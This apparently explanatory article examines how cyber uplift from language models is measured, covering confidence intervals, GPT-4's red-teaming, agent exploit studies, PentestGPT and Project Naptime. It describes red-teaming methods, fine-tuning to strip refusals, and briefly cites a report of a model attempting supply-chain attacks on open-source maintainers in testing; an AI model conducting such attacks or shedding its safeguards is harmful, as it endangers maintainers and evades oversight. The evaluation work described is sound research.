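# Cyber uplift evidence from older and fine-tuned language models, and how far it applies to newer ones

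## What cyber uplift means and how it is measured

Cyber uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person or group achieves in offensive security work, compared with the same people using only their other resources. Offensive security work means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain security flaws, write code and, when connected to the right software, operate a computer. These abilities are useful both to people who defend networks and to people who break into them. Since 2023, AI developers, government institutes and academic groups have therefore tested models on offensive security work, and many of these tests are meant to measure uplift, directly or indirectly.

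Developers use the results of cyber uplift studies when they decide what to release and with which safeguards. Most of the models in the published experiments have since been surpassed, so readers have to judge whether an older finding still holds. That judgement depends on what the researchers measured.

### The definition, with an example

In its simplest form,

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

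In a hypothetical trial, a researcher gives 200 computer science students with no experience of attacking systems the same exercise and up to eight hours to finish it. Half of them, chosen at random, get an AI model, and everyone may use a search engine. If 36 of the 100 students with the model finish, compared with 24 of the 100 without it, the uplift is 12 percentage points.

By the usual formula for a difference between two proportions, the 95% confidence interval for the twelve-point difference runs from about −1 to +25 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher would have to report a null result, meaning no statistically detectable effect. But the same data are compatible with a model that doubles the students' success rate.

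To plan for this, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers recruit enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If no effect turns up, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a bound fixed beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, is stricter about false alarms. It sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would make a null result in the invented trial even more likely. For questions about misuse, missing a real effect seems worse than a false alarm, which favours the approach of Vaccaro and colleagues. Reporting the whole interval would be more useful to readers than either threshold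 alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues also prefer a different formula, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. For the invented trial, this ratio is 1.5. The choice of formula can change which result looks alarming. If 1 in 100 students succeeds at a harder exercise without AI and 4 in 100 succeed with it, the difference is only 3 points, but the ratio is 4. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite however few succeed with it, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a new capability. The ratio highlights tasks that people could barely do before, but it is unstable at small counts. In the harder exercise, one more success in the group without AI would halve it from 4 to 2. This instability is a fair reason to keep the difference as the definition of uplift and use the ratio as a supplement.

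Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND, a research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, without a human in the comparison. The guidelines prefer the neutral term "treatment effect", because access to AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording success at several points in a long procedure, because a single success rate doesn't show where the AI helped. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, which also consist of many steps.

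Studies also need to define "without AI". For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. Their control groups varied widely. Some had only basic internet search, while others could use human experts or alternative software. A model that looks valuable compared with a search engine may add little compared with a knowledgeable colleague. As AI features spread through ordinary tools, a control group without any AI also becomes harder to arrange and less realistic.

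### Knowledge, autonomous capability and human uplift

Reports on AI and hacking often don't distinguish between the security knowledge a model shows in its answers, what it achieves by itself, and what people achieve with its help.

Researchers test a model's knowledge with sets of questions, or by having specialists converse with it and judge its answers. Autonomous capability is what a model achieves on a task without human help, and researchers test it by giving the model tools and a goal and checking whether it reaches the goal. Measuring human uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. It estimated an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest of three attack exercises, though the study's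 uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

A high score on one of these does not determine the scores on the others. The numbers below are invented, and the task set is the same throughout.

| Hypothetical model | Security exam | Model alone | People without AI | People with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| B | 70% | 5% | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
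| C | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Model A passes the exam but helps hardly anyone, perhaps because its users cannot turn a correct explanation into a working action. Model B has less knowledge and does no better by itself, yet its uplift is large. This can happen when a person can easily fix what makes the model fail. Such failures occur in real tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) traced the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss model at security exercises mostly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too soon. A human user could correct some of these.

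Model C is the only one that does better alone than when people use it, perhaps because they interrupt it, ignore its advice or run into refusals. The human trial therefore understates what an attacker could achieve by letting the model work alone. To detect such gaps, Vaccaro and colleagues call for every study to test people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

Informal red-teaming, in which experts try a model on problems of their own choosing, fits none of the columns because it has no fixed tasks, control group or scoring rule. It can show that a model does something dangerous, but not how often or for whom. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools, so the uplift stays unmeasured.

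### Exercises, and ways to get more out of a model

Most cyber tests use one of two formats. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security exercise in which a player recovers a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system or file. Security competitions produce many CTFs, from school to professional level, and a computer can score them. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must carry out many connected steps. One range in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has nine flags, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach. A model that does well on CTFs can still fail on a range. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did well on the easiest CTFs but scored 0% on their ranges unless it received hints, and they note that even those ranges were simpler than real company networks.

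A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort made to get its best performance through prompts, tools, training or more computation. If testers make little effort, a low score may understate what the model can do, and a more patient attacker could get better results.

Fine-tuning, one form of elicitation, means training an existing model further on selected data or tasks. Security researchers can use it to remove refusals, so that the model applies skills it already has to requests it would otherwise turn down, or to add skill. If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, the researcher has to find out which of the two happened, because removing refusals does not help a model that never refused.

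Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the model and train it further. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and fix a weakness after release, but nobody can recall published weights. The UK AI Security Institute adds that basic techniques can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals with few resources, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any additional monitoring. A test of the model as released is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could make it do.

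### Four components of a result

Any result can change if the model, the test set-up, the tasks or, in human studies, the group of users changes.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Developers update commercial systems without notice, and the safeguards change as well. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was preparing a cybersecurity study when a publicly available model began to refuse more requests under the same name, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. A fine-tuned copy should also count as a different model, even when reports use the original's name.

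The test set-up is everything around the model: its tools and instructions, the number of attempts, the time limit and the token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write while working on one task. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the set-up for one leading model and, without changing the model, raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved set-up, the model also needed only about 13% of the original token budget to reach a success rate of 25%. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on cyber ranges rose by a similar amount each time the computation budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau, so a score on a range is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

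The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent, so either figure could describe its performance. The 65% figure is relevant only if an attacker can fail up to nine times and keep trying, which they often can't do on a live system that someone is monitoring.

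The choice of tasks also limits what a study can show. Researchers can test only a few of the many routes an attacker might take, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody studied. If a task is so easy that everyone finishes it, or so hard that nobody does, the measured uplift will be close to zero whatever the model can do.

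Users differ in both security skill and skill with AI. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning the tools. Uplift could therefore rise without any change to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, contains similar remarks from people who run uplift studies in those fields. Researchers also cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students and professionals instead.

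All this means that comparisons across studies can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model in a chat window solves 10% of a task set and a newer model with a full set of tools solves 50%. The 40-point gap mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the tools. Separating them would require testing the older model with the tools and the newer model in the chat window. If those tests gave 20% and 15% respectively, the change of model would be worth 5 points in the chat window and 30 points with tools. There would be no single figure for the newer model's contribution, because the model and the tools increase each other's effect.

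Those two extra tests take little work when the model works alone, but much more when people take part, because every new condition needs fresh participants. Sometimes the tests are impossible because the developer has withdrawn the older model. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone who kept the files can test them again years later with better tools. If two studies differ in model, set-up, tasks and users, and nobody has tested the combinations in between, we cannot tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the model alone.

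### When the models appeared

Researchers use "model generation" for models released at about the same time with similar general capability, and "frontier models" for the most capable models available at a given date. Release dates are a rough guide to both. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss four months after o3, but Wallace and colleagues found that it scored no higher than o3 on any of their cyber tests.

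| Model (developer) | Release or announcement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | July 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder (Alibaba) | November 2024 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Announced December 2024, released April 2025 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 |
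| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 |

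## Expert probing of GPT-4 before its 2023 release

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model and which safeguards it added. The card's cybersecurity findings, published in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), rest on informal red-teaming. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, mostly from thirteen fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It chose them for their earlier research or experience, and acknowledged that this favoured people with higher education or industry careers and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It acknowledged that the selection probably also favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

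### What the testers tried and what they found

OpenAI contracted security specialists to test whether GPT-4 could help people find and assess software vulnerabilities and build exploits, the code used to attack them. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but it performed poorly at building exploits for them.

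Experts also tested GPT-4 on social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people into revealing information or granting access. The model did poorly at listing suitable targets and using recent facts. But when a tester supplied background on a target, it drafted realistic messages. One expert used it in an ordinary phishing workflow to write emails aimed at a company's employees.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was useful for some smaller tasks and might speed up others, such as going through logs, but was limited by its short context window and its tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things confidently. OpenAI found it no better than existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or moving through a network, and worse for complex work such as finding new vulnerabilities. It judged GPT-4's cyber capabilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier language models, but expected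 the cost of some steps of an attack to keep falling.

These are modest and plausible conclusions. But a reader who wants to estimate uplift from them finds most of the necessary information missing.

| Needed to judge uplift | In the card's cybersecurity section |
|---|---|
| Testers | Outside experts; no number and no skill levels |
| Model version | No version named for the experts' findings |
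| Tasks | Broad types of task; no list |
| Attempts | No number |
| Definition of success | None |
| Comparison without the model | A verdict against existing tools; no measurements |

### Why such findings do not measure uplift

OpenAI's experts had no control group, so their tests can't show how much GPT-4 raised anyone's success rate. They compared GPT-4 with tools they already knew, which is sensible for a professional but doesn't measure uplift. Their judgments could understate the help to beginners, because a specialist with good tools may gain nothing from a model that could take a beginner through half of the work. They could also overstate it, because a specialist may notice and fix a mistake that would stop a beginner. Some kind of comparison was possible, since testers for the system card's section on weapons proliferation put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines.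 They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains no such measurement for cybersecurity.

The testers' choice of tasks adds another uncertainty. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one for GPT-4. In some exercises with tight time limits, testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harder areas may have gone untested. Expert teams generally had more time, and the work on GPT-4 lasted six or seven months. But their results would still depend on the tasks they chose, because a model that does well at finding flaws in short textbook programs will fail at the hardest job of the past year. A summary of a tester's experience would therefore be hard to interpret without the task list.

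Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. If a model produces an exploit that works after the tester corrects two lines, one expert may record a failure and another a success with minor help. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn that judging answers gets harder as models improve, because the judges need to know more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2024) reduced the problem by scoring answers as correct or incorrect and tasks as complete or incomplete. When it used a language model as the grader, it checked a sample of the grades against human grades where necessary. In a CTF, evaluators can judge at least the end result by whether the model found the hidden string.

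Selective reporting is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI calls the example conversations in its card "cherry picked". One of them shows the launch version of GPT-4 listing five weaknesses in a piece of code. This shows that the model could do so once, for this code, but how often it missed weaknesses or invented them remains unknown. GPT-4's card is not unusual in this respect. Feffer and colleagues found that organisations had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six exercises they examined, and that no standard existed for what to disclose. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers add that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

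GPT-4 also changed while the experts were testing it. They first tested early versions with few safety measures, then precursors of the launch version. Because OpenAI was training the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, a failed attempt on a later version could mean either that GPT-4 lacked the skill or that it refused. The final version was also more capable, with a longer context window and better problem-solving. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, never had access to that version. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test and fine-tune it before anyone could judge these abilities reliably. The same caution seems right for the cyber findings, since OpenAI gave a short context window as one of two explanations for GPT-4's weakness in cybersecurity.

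### What "we tried and it failed" rules out

Suppose that the verdict on exploits rested on ten attempts, all of them failures. (Ten is only an illustration.) If the model succeeds in each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

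Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in four. For n attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
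| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Low success rates are therefore hard to rule out, and they matter if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The formula also overstates how much can be learned from repeated attempts by one tester, because they share that person's habits, phrasing and blind spots. Suppose 30% of experts would find an approach that works half of the time, while the other 70% would use approaches that never work. A randomly chosen expert then succeeds in 15% of attempts on average. If ten different experts make one attempt each, the probability that all ten fail is about 20%. If one expert makes all ten attempts, that probability is 70%, almost entirely because the expert is likely to have an approach that never works. Nine further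 attempts by the same person therefore add little information. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts must succeed or fail together, they count as one attempt and the upper bound is 95%.

Testers also learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. Later attempts are then better than earlier ones, and testers who stop after ten may stop just before finding the approach that works.

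More attempts and more testers would fix some of this, but the bound would still apply only to the model and test set-up used. OpenAI explicitly excluded custom fine-tuning from its card, so its experts' failures, however many, could not have shown what a fine-tuned GPT-4 would do. Repeated failures by one version of a model also cannot rule out success by a newer one. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's model could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI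 tests*.

### The case for informal red-teaming

People who defend informal red-teaming can accept nearly all of these points, because they mostly value it for other things than measurement.

One advantage of expert probing is that it can start as soon as the model is available, without anyone building a benchmark or recruiting participants for a trial. However, Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's own probing campaigns as requiring a lot of time and money, and they doubt that less well-funded organisations could use the method at scale.

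The stronger argument for red-teaming is that it can find failures nobody thought to test for. When a model gains a new ability, there may be no reliable benchmark for it and not enough experience to know what a good one would measure. Red-teamers probing GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. A test that scored only the content of the spoken answers would have missed this. Feffer and colleagues concede that in each of their six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

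Such discoveries can guide formal tests. GPT-4's red-teamers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then tested whether one model could decipher text that GPT-4 had encrypted or compressed. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI expanded the red-teamers' prompts into a larger automated test set. Once an informal finding becomes a fixed test, a developer can repeat it on the next model quickly and with little effort.

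The usual defence of red-teaming works much better for successes than for failures. If an expert gets a model to do something dangerous, the model can do it, regardless of how many attempts it took or how the expert chose the task. GPT-4's phishing messages are evidence of this kind, although they don't show how many more people would have fallen for them than for messages written by a human. What an expert's failure shows does depend on such details, and the system card omits them. GPT-4 looked safe to release in this field because experts failed to get it to build exploits and find new vulnerabilities, and the usual defence gives little support to conclusions drawn from those failures.

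Ahmad and colleagues also note that findings from an early version may become obsolete once a developer improves the model's capabilities or adds safeguards. Old findings can understate the risk from the product people now use if its capabilities have improved, or overstate it if safeguards have been added. Early versions may also be poor guides to capability because models are harder to use before their developers have trained them to follow instructions. OpenAI left the most basic version of GPT-4 out of its analysis because the experts found it difficult to work with.

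Feffer and colleagues would keep red-teaming, but they argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer, covering the exact model version, the kind of attacker the exercise represents, the criteria for success, the make-up of the team, whether the testers' resources match an attacker's, and whether others could reproduce the exercise. Answers would fill most of the gaps in the cyber section of GPT-4's system card. The charge of theatre seems too harsh for the card itself, since OpenAI wrote in it that its red-teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. The charge fits better when someone cites the card as proof that GPT-4 could not help attackers.

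### From conversations to fixed tests

AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023 and says its testing moved from chat-based probing to CTFs and then to simulated multi-step attacks. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI's early description of its methods, automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of a model, and specialists use the results to decide where to probe further. By May 2024, the institute was also giving models CTFs of the kind high-school students solve, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

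By 2026, AISI was publishing the number of runs and the token budget along with its results, so readers could calculate the uncertainty themselves. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. That interval is wide, but readers can't calculate one at all from the 2023 card.

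Amazon combined fixed tests with expert probing when it assessed Nova Premier. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro, on a set of security questions and 40 public CTFs. Nova Premier did better on the questions, but its success rate on the CTFs was unchanged. Testers who only talked to the two models might have mistaken the gain in knowledge for a gain in attacking skill.

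Forty exercises is a small sample, though. If each model had solved 8 of them (an invented figure), the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 17 percentage points in either direction, treating the two sets of results as independent. Comparing the models exercise by exercise might narrow the interval, but "unchanged" would still allow for a considerable improvement.

Content filters were active during these tests, so a failure could again reflect either refusal or inability. In one exercise, a filter stopped the model before it could finish. In several others, the model outlined a correct approach but failed to complete it. Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model hold back, but a model without the skill to finish would behave the same way. Running the exercises again without filters would help separate the two explanations. METR, an organisation that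 evaluates AI models, recommended this kind of check for some of the tests it reviewed in a separate part of Amazon's assessment, on AI research.

For the expert part, Amazon's internal security teams tried to develop malware with the model's help and had it look for serious flaws in versions of open-source programs that predated the fixes. They reported that the model deflected dangerous requests or that content filters intervened, and concluded that it met Amazon's safety requirements. Krishna and colleagues give no number of testers or attempts, no control group and no count of flaws found or missed. The result is mainly evidence about the safeguards and doesn't show what the model could do for somebody who got around them. In these respects, Amazon's cyber probing in 2025 was hardly better documented than OpenAI's in 2023.

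The biological part of the same assessment was more rigorous. Nemesys Insights, an outside company, gave the model 120 prompts, and three experts scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety. This design also has no control group, but it has fixed tasks and a scoring rule, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't work for cybersecurity. Amazon reports no outside review of its cyber tests.

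Other developers have also used outside testers in this area. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a few specialised private testers, such as METR and the security company Irregular, and a few government bodies carried out outside assessments, mostly capability tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on external testing. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, reports that outside partners tested the model before release and that it was the first to complete a private cyber range from start to finish. Completing a range is a much clearer result than an expert's impression of a conversation.

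Outside testers now publish their own accounts as well. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 (15%) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures remain as hard to interpret as they were in 2023. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of equally hard problems, with one attempt at each, Astra's true success rate on such problems could still be as high as 35%. OpenAI has made a similar point about its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In a September 2026 revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, it added that seeing no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other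 settings.

Experts still probe models alongside these suites. Socket reports that in expert-led assessments at OpenAI, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and produced a working exploit within 12 hours. Even without a control group, this is enough to show that the 2023 conclusion about GPT-4's ability to build exploits doesn't apply to Astra. Measuring uplift, in this case how much time Astra saved the experts, would require knowing how long they would have taken without it.

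## GPT-4 agents in 2024 and the effect of the test set-up

By 2024, several groups were testing GPT-4 as an agent, in a loop where the model chooses an action, software or a person carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In the three projects below, researchers did not train the model further. They changed only its instructions, its tools, how it kept track of earlier results and how many attempts it got. GPT-4 sometimes did much better than its 2023 system card suggested, so it matters how much of a low score comes from the model and how much from the test.

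### Attacks on known vulnerabilities

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten models on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that remain unpatched on some systems. Fourteen came from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, and one from a 2017 research paper on attacks against databases. The flaws affected websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolated containers. CVE rated the severity of eight of them as high or critical. The team could only use flaws that it managed to reproduce in open-source software, so the 15 are not a random sample of public vulnerabilities.

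The agent was 91 lines of code and gave the model a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search. Given the public description of each flaw and five attempts at it, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (86.7%) at least once. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models never succeeded. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also found nothing, though the team could not run them on several of the flaws.

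Without the description, GPT-4 had to find the flaw before exploiting it, and it succeeded on only 1 of the 15 (7%). The samples are small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 60% to 98% with the description and near zero to 32% without it. GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

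Part of that difficulty may have come from the agent. It took fewer actions on average without the description (21.3) than with it (24.3), although the task was much harder. It typically picked one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider other types. Fang and colleagues thought that a planning component and sub-agents would help. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces the abstract of a later paper on this approach, which reports that teams of agents could exploit real vulnerabilities that nobody had described to them.

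### Did GPT-4 just look up the answers?

Ten days after the paper appeared, Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, argued that GPT-4 had probably relied on other people's exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the official database entries linked to them. An agent with web search could have found them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a description, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. He reports this for one vulnerability and doesn't say how many attempts he made. In his view, the paper showed that GPT-4 is useful for automation because it can join existing pieces, but gave no evidence that it can develop exploits.

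In Fang and colleagues' test, 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised exploits for them in training. The agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%), but it could have found the exploits online during the test.

The comparison with and without the description also doesn't show whether GPT-4 worked out the exploits or found ready-made ones. A description explains what is wrong with the software and provides words to search for, so removing it should sharply lower the score in either case. The score fell from 87% to 7%. To tell which happened, the researchers would have needed to run the agent with the descriptions but without web search, or to publish a record of the pages it opened. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, and Rohlf complains that they released neither the agent's code nor the model's outputs.

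Rohlf's objection doesn't explain all of GPT-4's results. He found exploits for 11 vulnerabilities and GPT-4 succeeded on 13, so at least two successes were on vulnerabilities for which he found none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the four vulnerabilities without a public exploit was probably the database attack, which researchers had described in 2017. But the other nine models scored zero in the same agent framework, so even if GPT-4 mostly found public exploits and got them to work, no other model in the test could do that.

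Rohlf seems right that the paper doesn't show GPT-4 developing exploits from descriptions alone. Uplift should be measured against what a person can do with a search engine, and the agent would mainly save such a person time. Fang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. But they did not time any experts, and the human figure assumes half an hour of work at $50 an hour. At that wage, an expert who needs less than about 11 minutes is cheaper than the agent, which seems possible when the exploit is a few lines long and already online.

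*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) offers some support for Rohlf. It tested models on five exercises with rewritten code, which should make it harder to reuse a known solution. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with the requests but produced no working exploit. However, GPT-4o typically made only one or two errors per attempt, and it might have succeeded in some cases if the set-up had given it more chances to test and correct its code.

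### What PentestGPT's 228.6% compares

Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PentestGPT*, found that chatbots were good at individual steps of this work but lost track of earlier findings and focused too much on the most recent topic. Their system, PentestGPT, therefore divides the job among three modules, each with its own conversation. One keeps a tree of finished and open tasks and selects the next, another turns that task into concrete instructions, and a third summarizes the output of security tools. A person carries out the instructions and reports the results.

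The researchers tested PentestGPT on 13 practice machines, which they had divided into 182 sub-tasks. In the paper's abstract, they report a 228.6% increase in task completion "compared to the GPT-3.5 model". PentestGPT was running on GPT-4 when it achieved this, so the figure combines a newer model with a better set-up. The separate results are in the paper:

| Sub-tasks completed, out of 182 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
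|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42 | 87 |
| Model with PentestGPT | 50 | 138 |

The reported 228.6% is the increase from 42 sub-tasks for GPT-3.5 alone to 138 for PentestGPT with GPT-4. With the model held constant, PentestGPT added 8 sub-tasks to GPT-3.5's total (19%) and 51 to GPT-4's (58.6%). Deng and colleagues also report the 58.6%, but not in the abstract. That figure is uncertain because another table in the paper lists 95 sub-tasks for GPT-4 alone, rather than 87, which would reduce the gain to 45%.

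The newer model completed 45 more sub-tasks than the older one without PentestGPT, and 88 more with it. The change of model therefore accounts for 47% of the total improvement if it is counted before the addition of PentestGPT, and 92% if it is counted after.

Deng and colleagues also removed PentestGPT's modules one at a time, using GPT-4 throughout. The system completed 115 sub-tasks without the module that condenses tool output, 100 without the one that writes instructions, and 74 without the one that maintains the task tree. The last result is worse than GPT-4 alone, which Deng and colleagues attribute to extra text from the remaining modules crowding out the original context. GPT-4's score on the same tasks therefore ranged from 74 to 138, depending on the set-up.

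None of these numbers measures uplift, because the paper contains no scored comparison of people with and without a model. Three certified penetration testers attempted the machines themselves to validate the benchmark. The numbers don't purely measure autonomous capability either. In the tests of the models alone, certified penetration testers carried out the model's instructions, with orders to follow them even when they were clearly wrong. PentestGPT also lets its user correct the task tree, which leaves room for human judgement.

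The researchers then tried PentestGPT on ten current machines from Hack The Box, a training platform, with five attempts at each. It succeeded on five machines, according to the paper's text and the results for individual machines, which show 17 successes in 50 attempts. However, the introduction reports four successful machines, and the total in the results table is six. PentestGPT also solved 9 of 21 challenges from an old CTF competition, enough for 24th place among 248 teams. That ranking is hard to interpret because PentestGPT again had five attempts at each challenge and needed only one success.

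Researchers who fine-tune small models for penetration testing have since used PentestGPT as a baseline. A claim to have beaten PentestGPT means little unless they say which model it ran on, because its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions differed by 88 completed sub-tasks.

### The same model before and after Project Naptime

Meta's test suite *CyberSecEval 2* gives clearer evidence about the effect of the test set-up, because a second team reran some of its tests on the same model. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) wrote software that generates small vulnerable programs, so that models could not have memorised the answers. For each program, the model had to produce an input that exploits the flaw. Most models failed to solve the tests completely, and the researchers concluded that language models needed more work before they could generate exploits autonomously.

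In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected to how Meta had posed the problems. A model received the program's code and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look through the code, do calculations in Python, observe the program as it ran and have its solution checked automatically. The model could make several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

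Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's procedure. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 0.02 on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and 0.16 on a harder set of memory flaws. Meta had reported 0.05 and 0.16, so there was little sign that the model had changed since. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Both rows for the harder set use a tool that Glazunov and Brand added to detect crashes more reliably.

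| GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, after correction of a flaw in the tests | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

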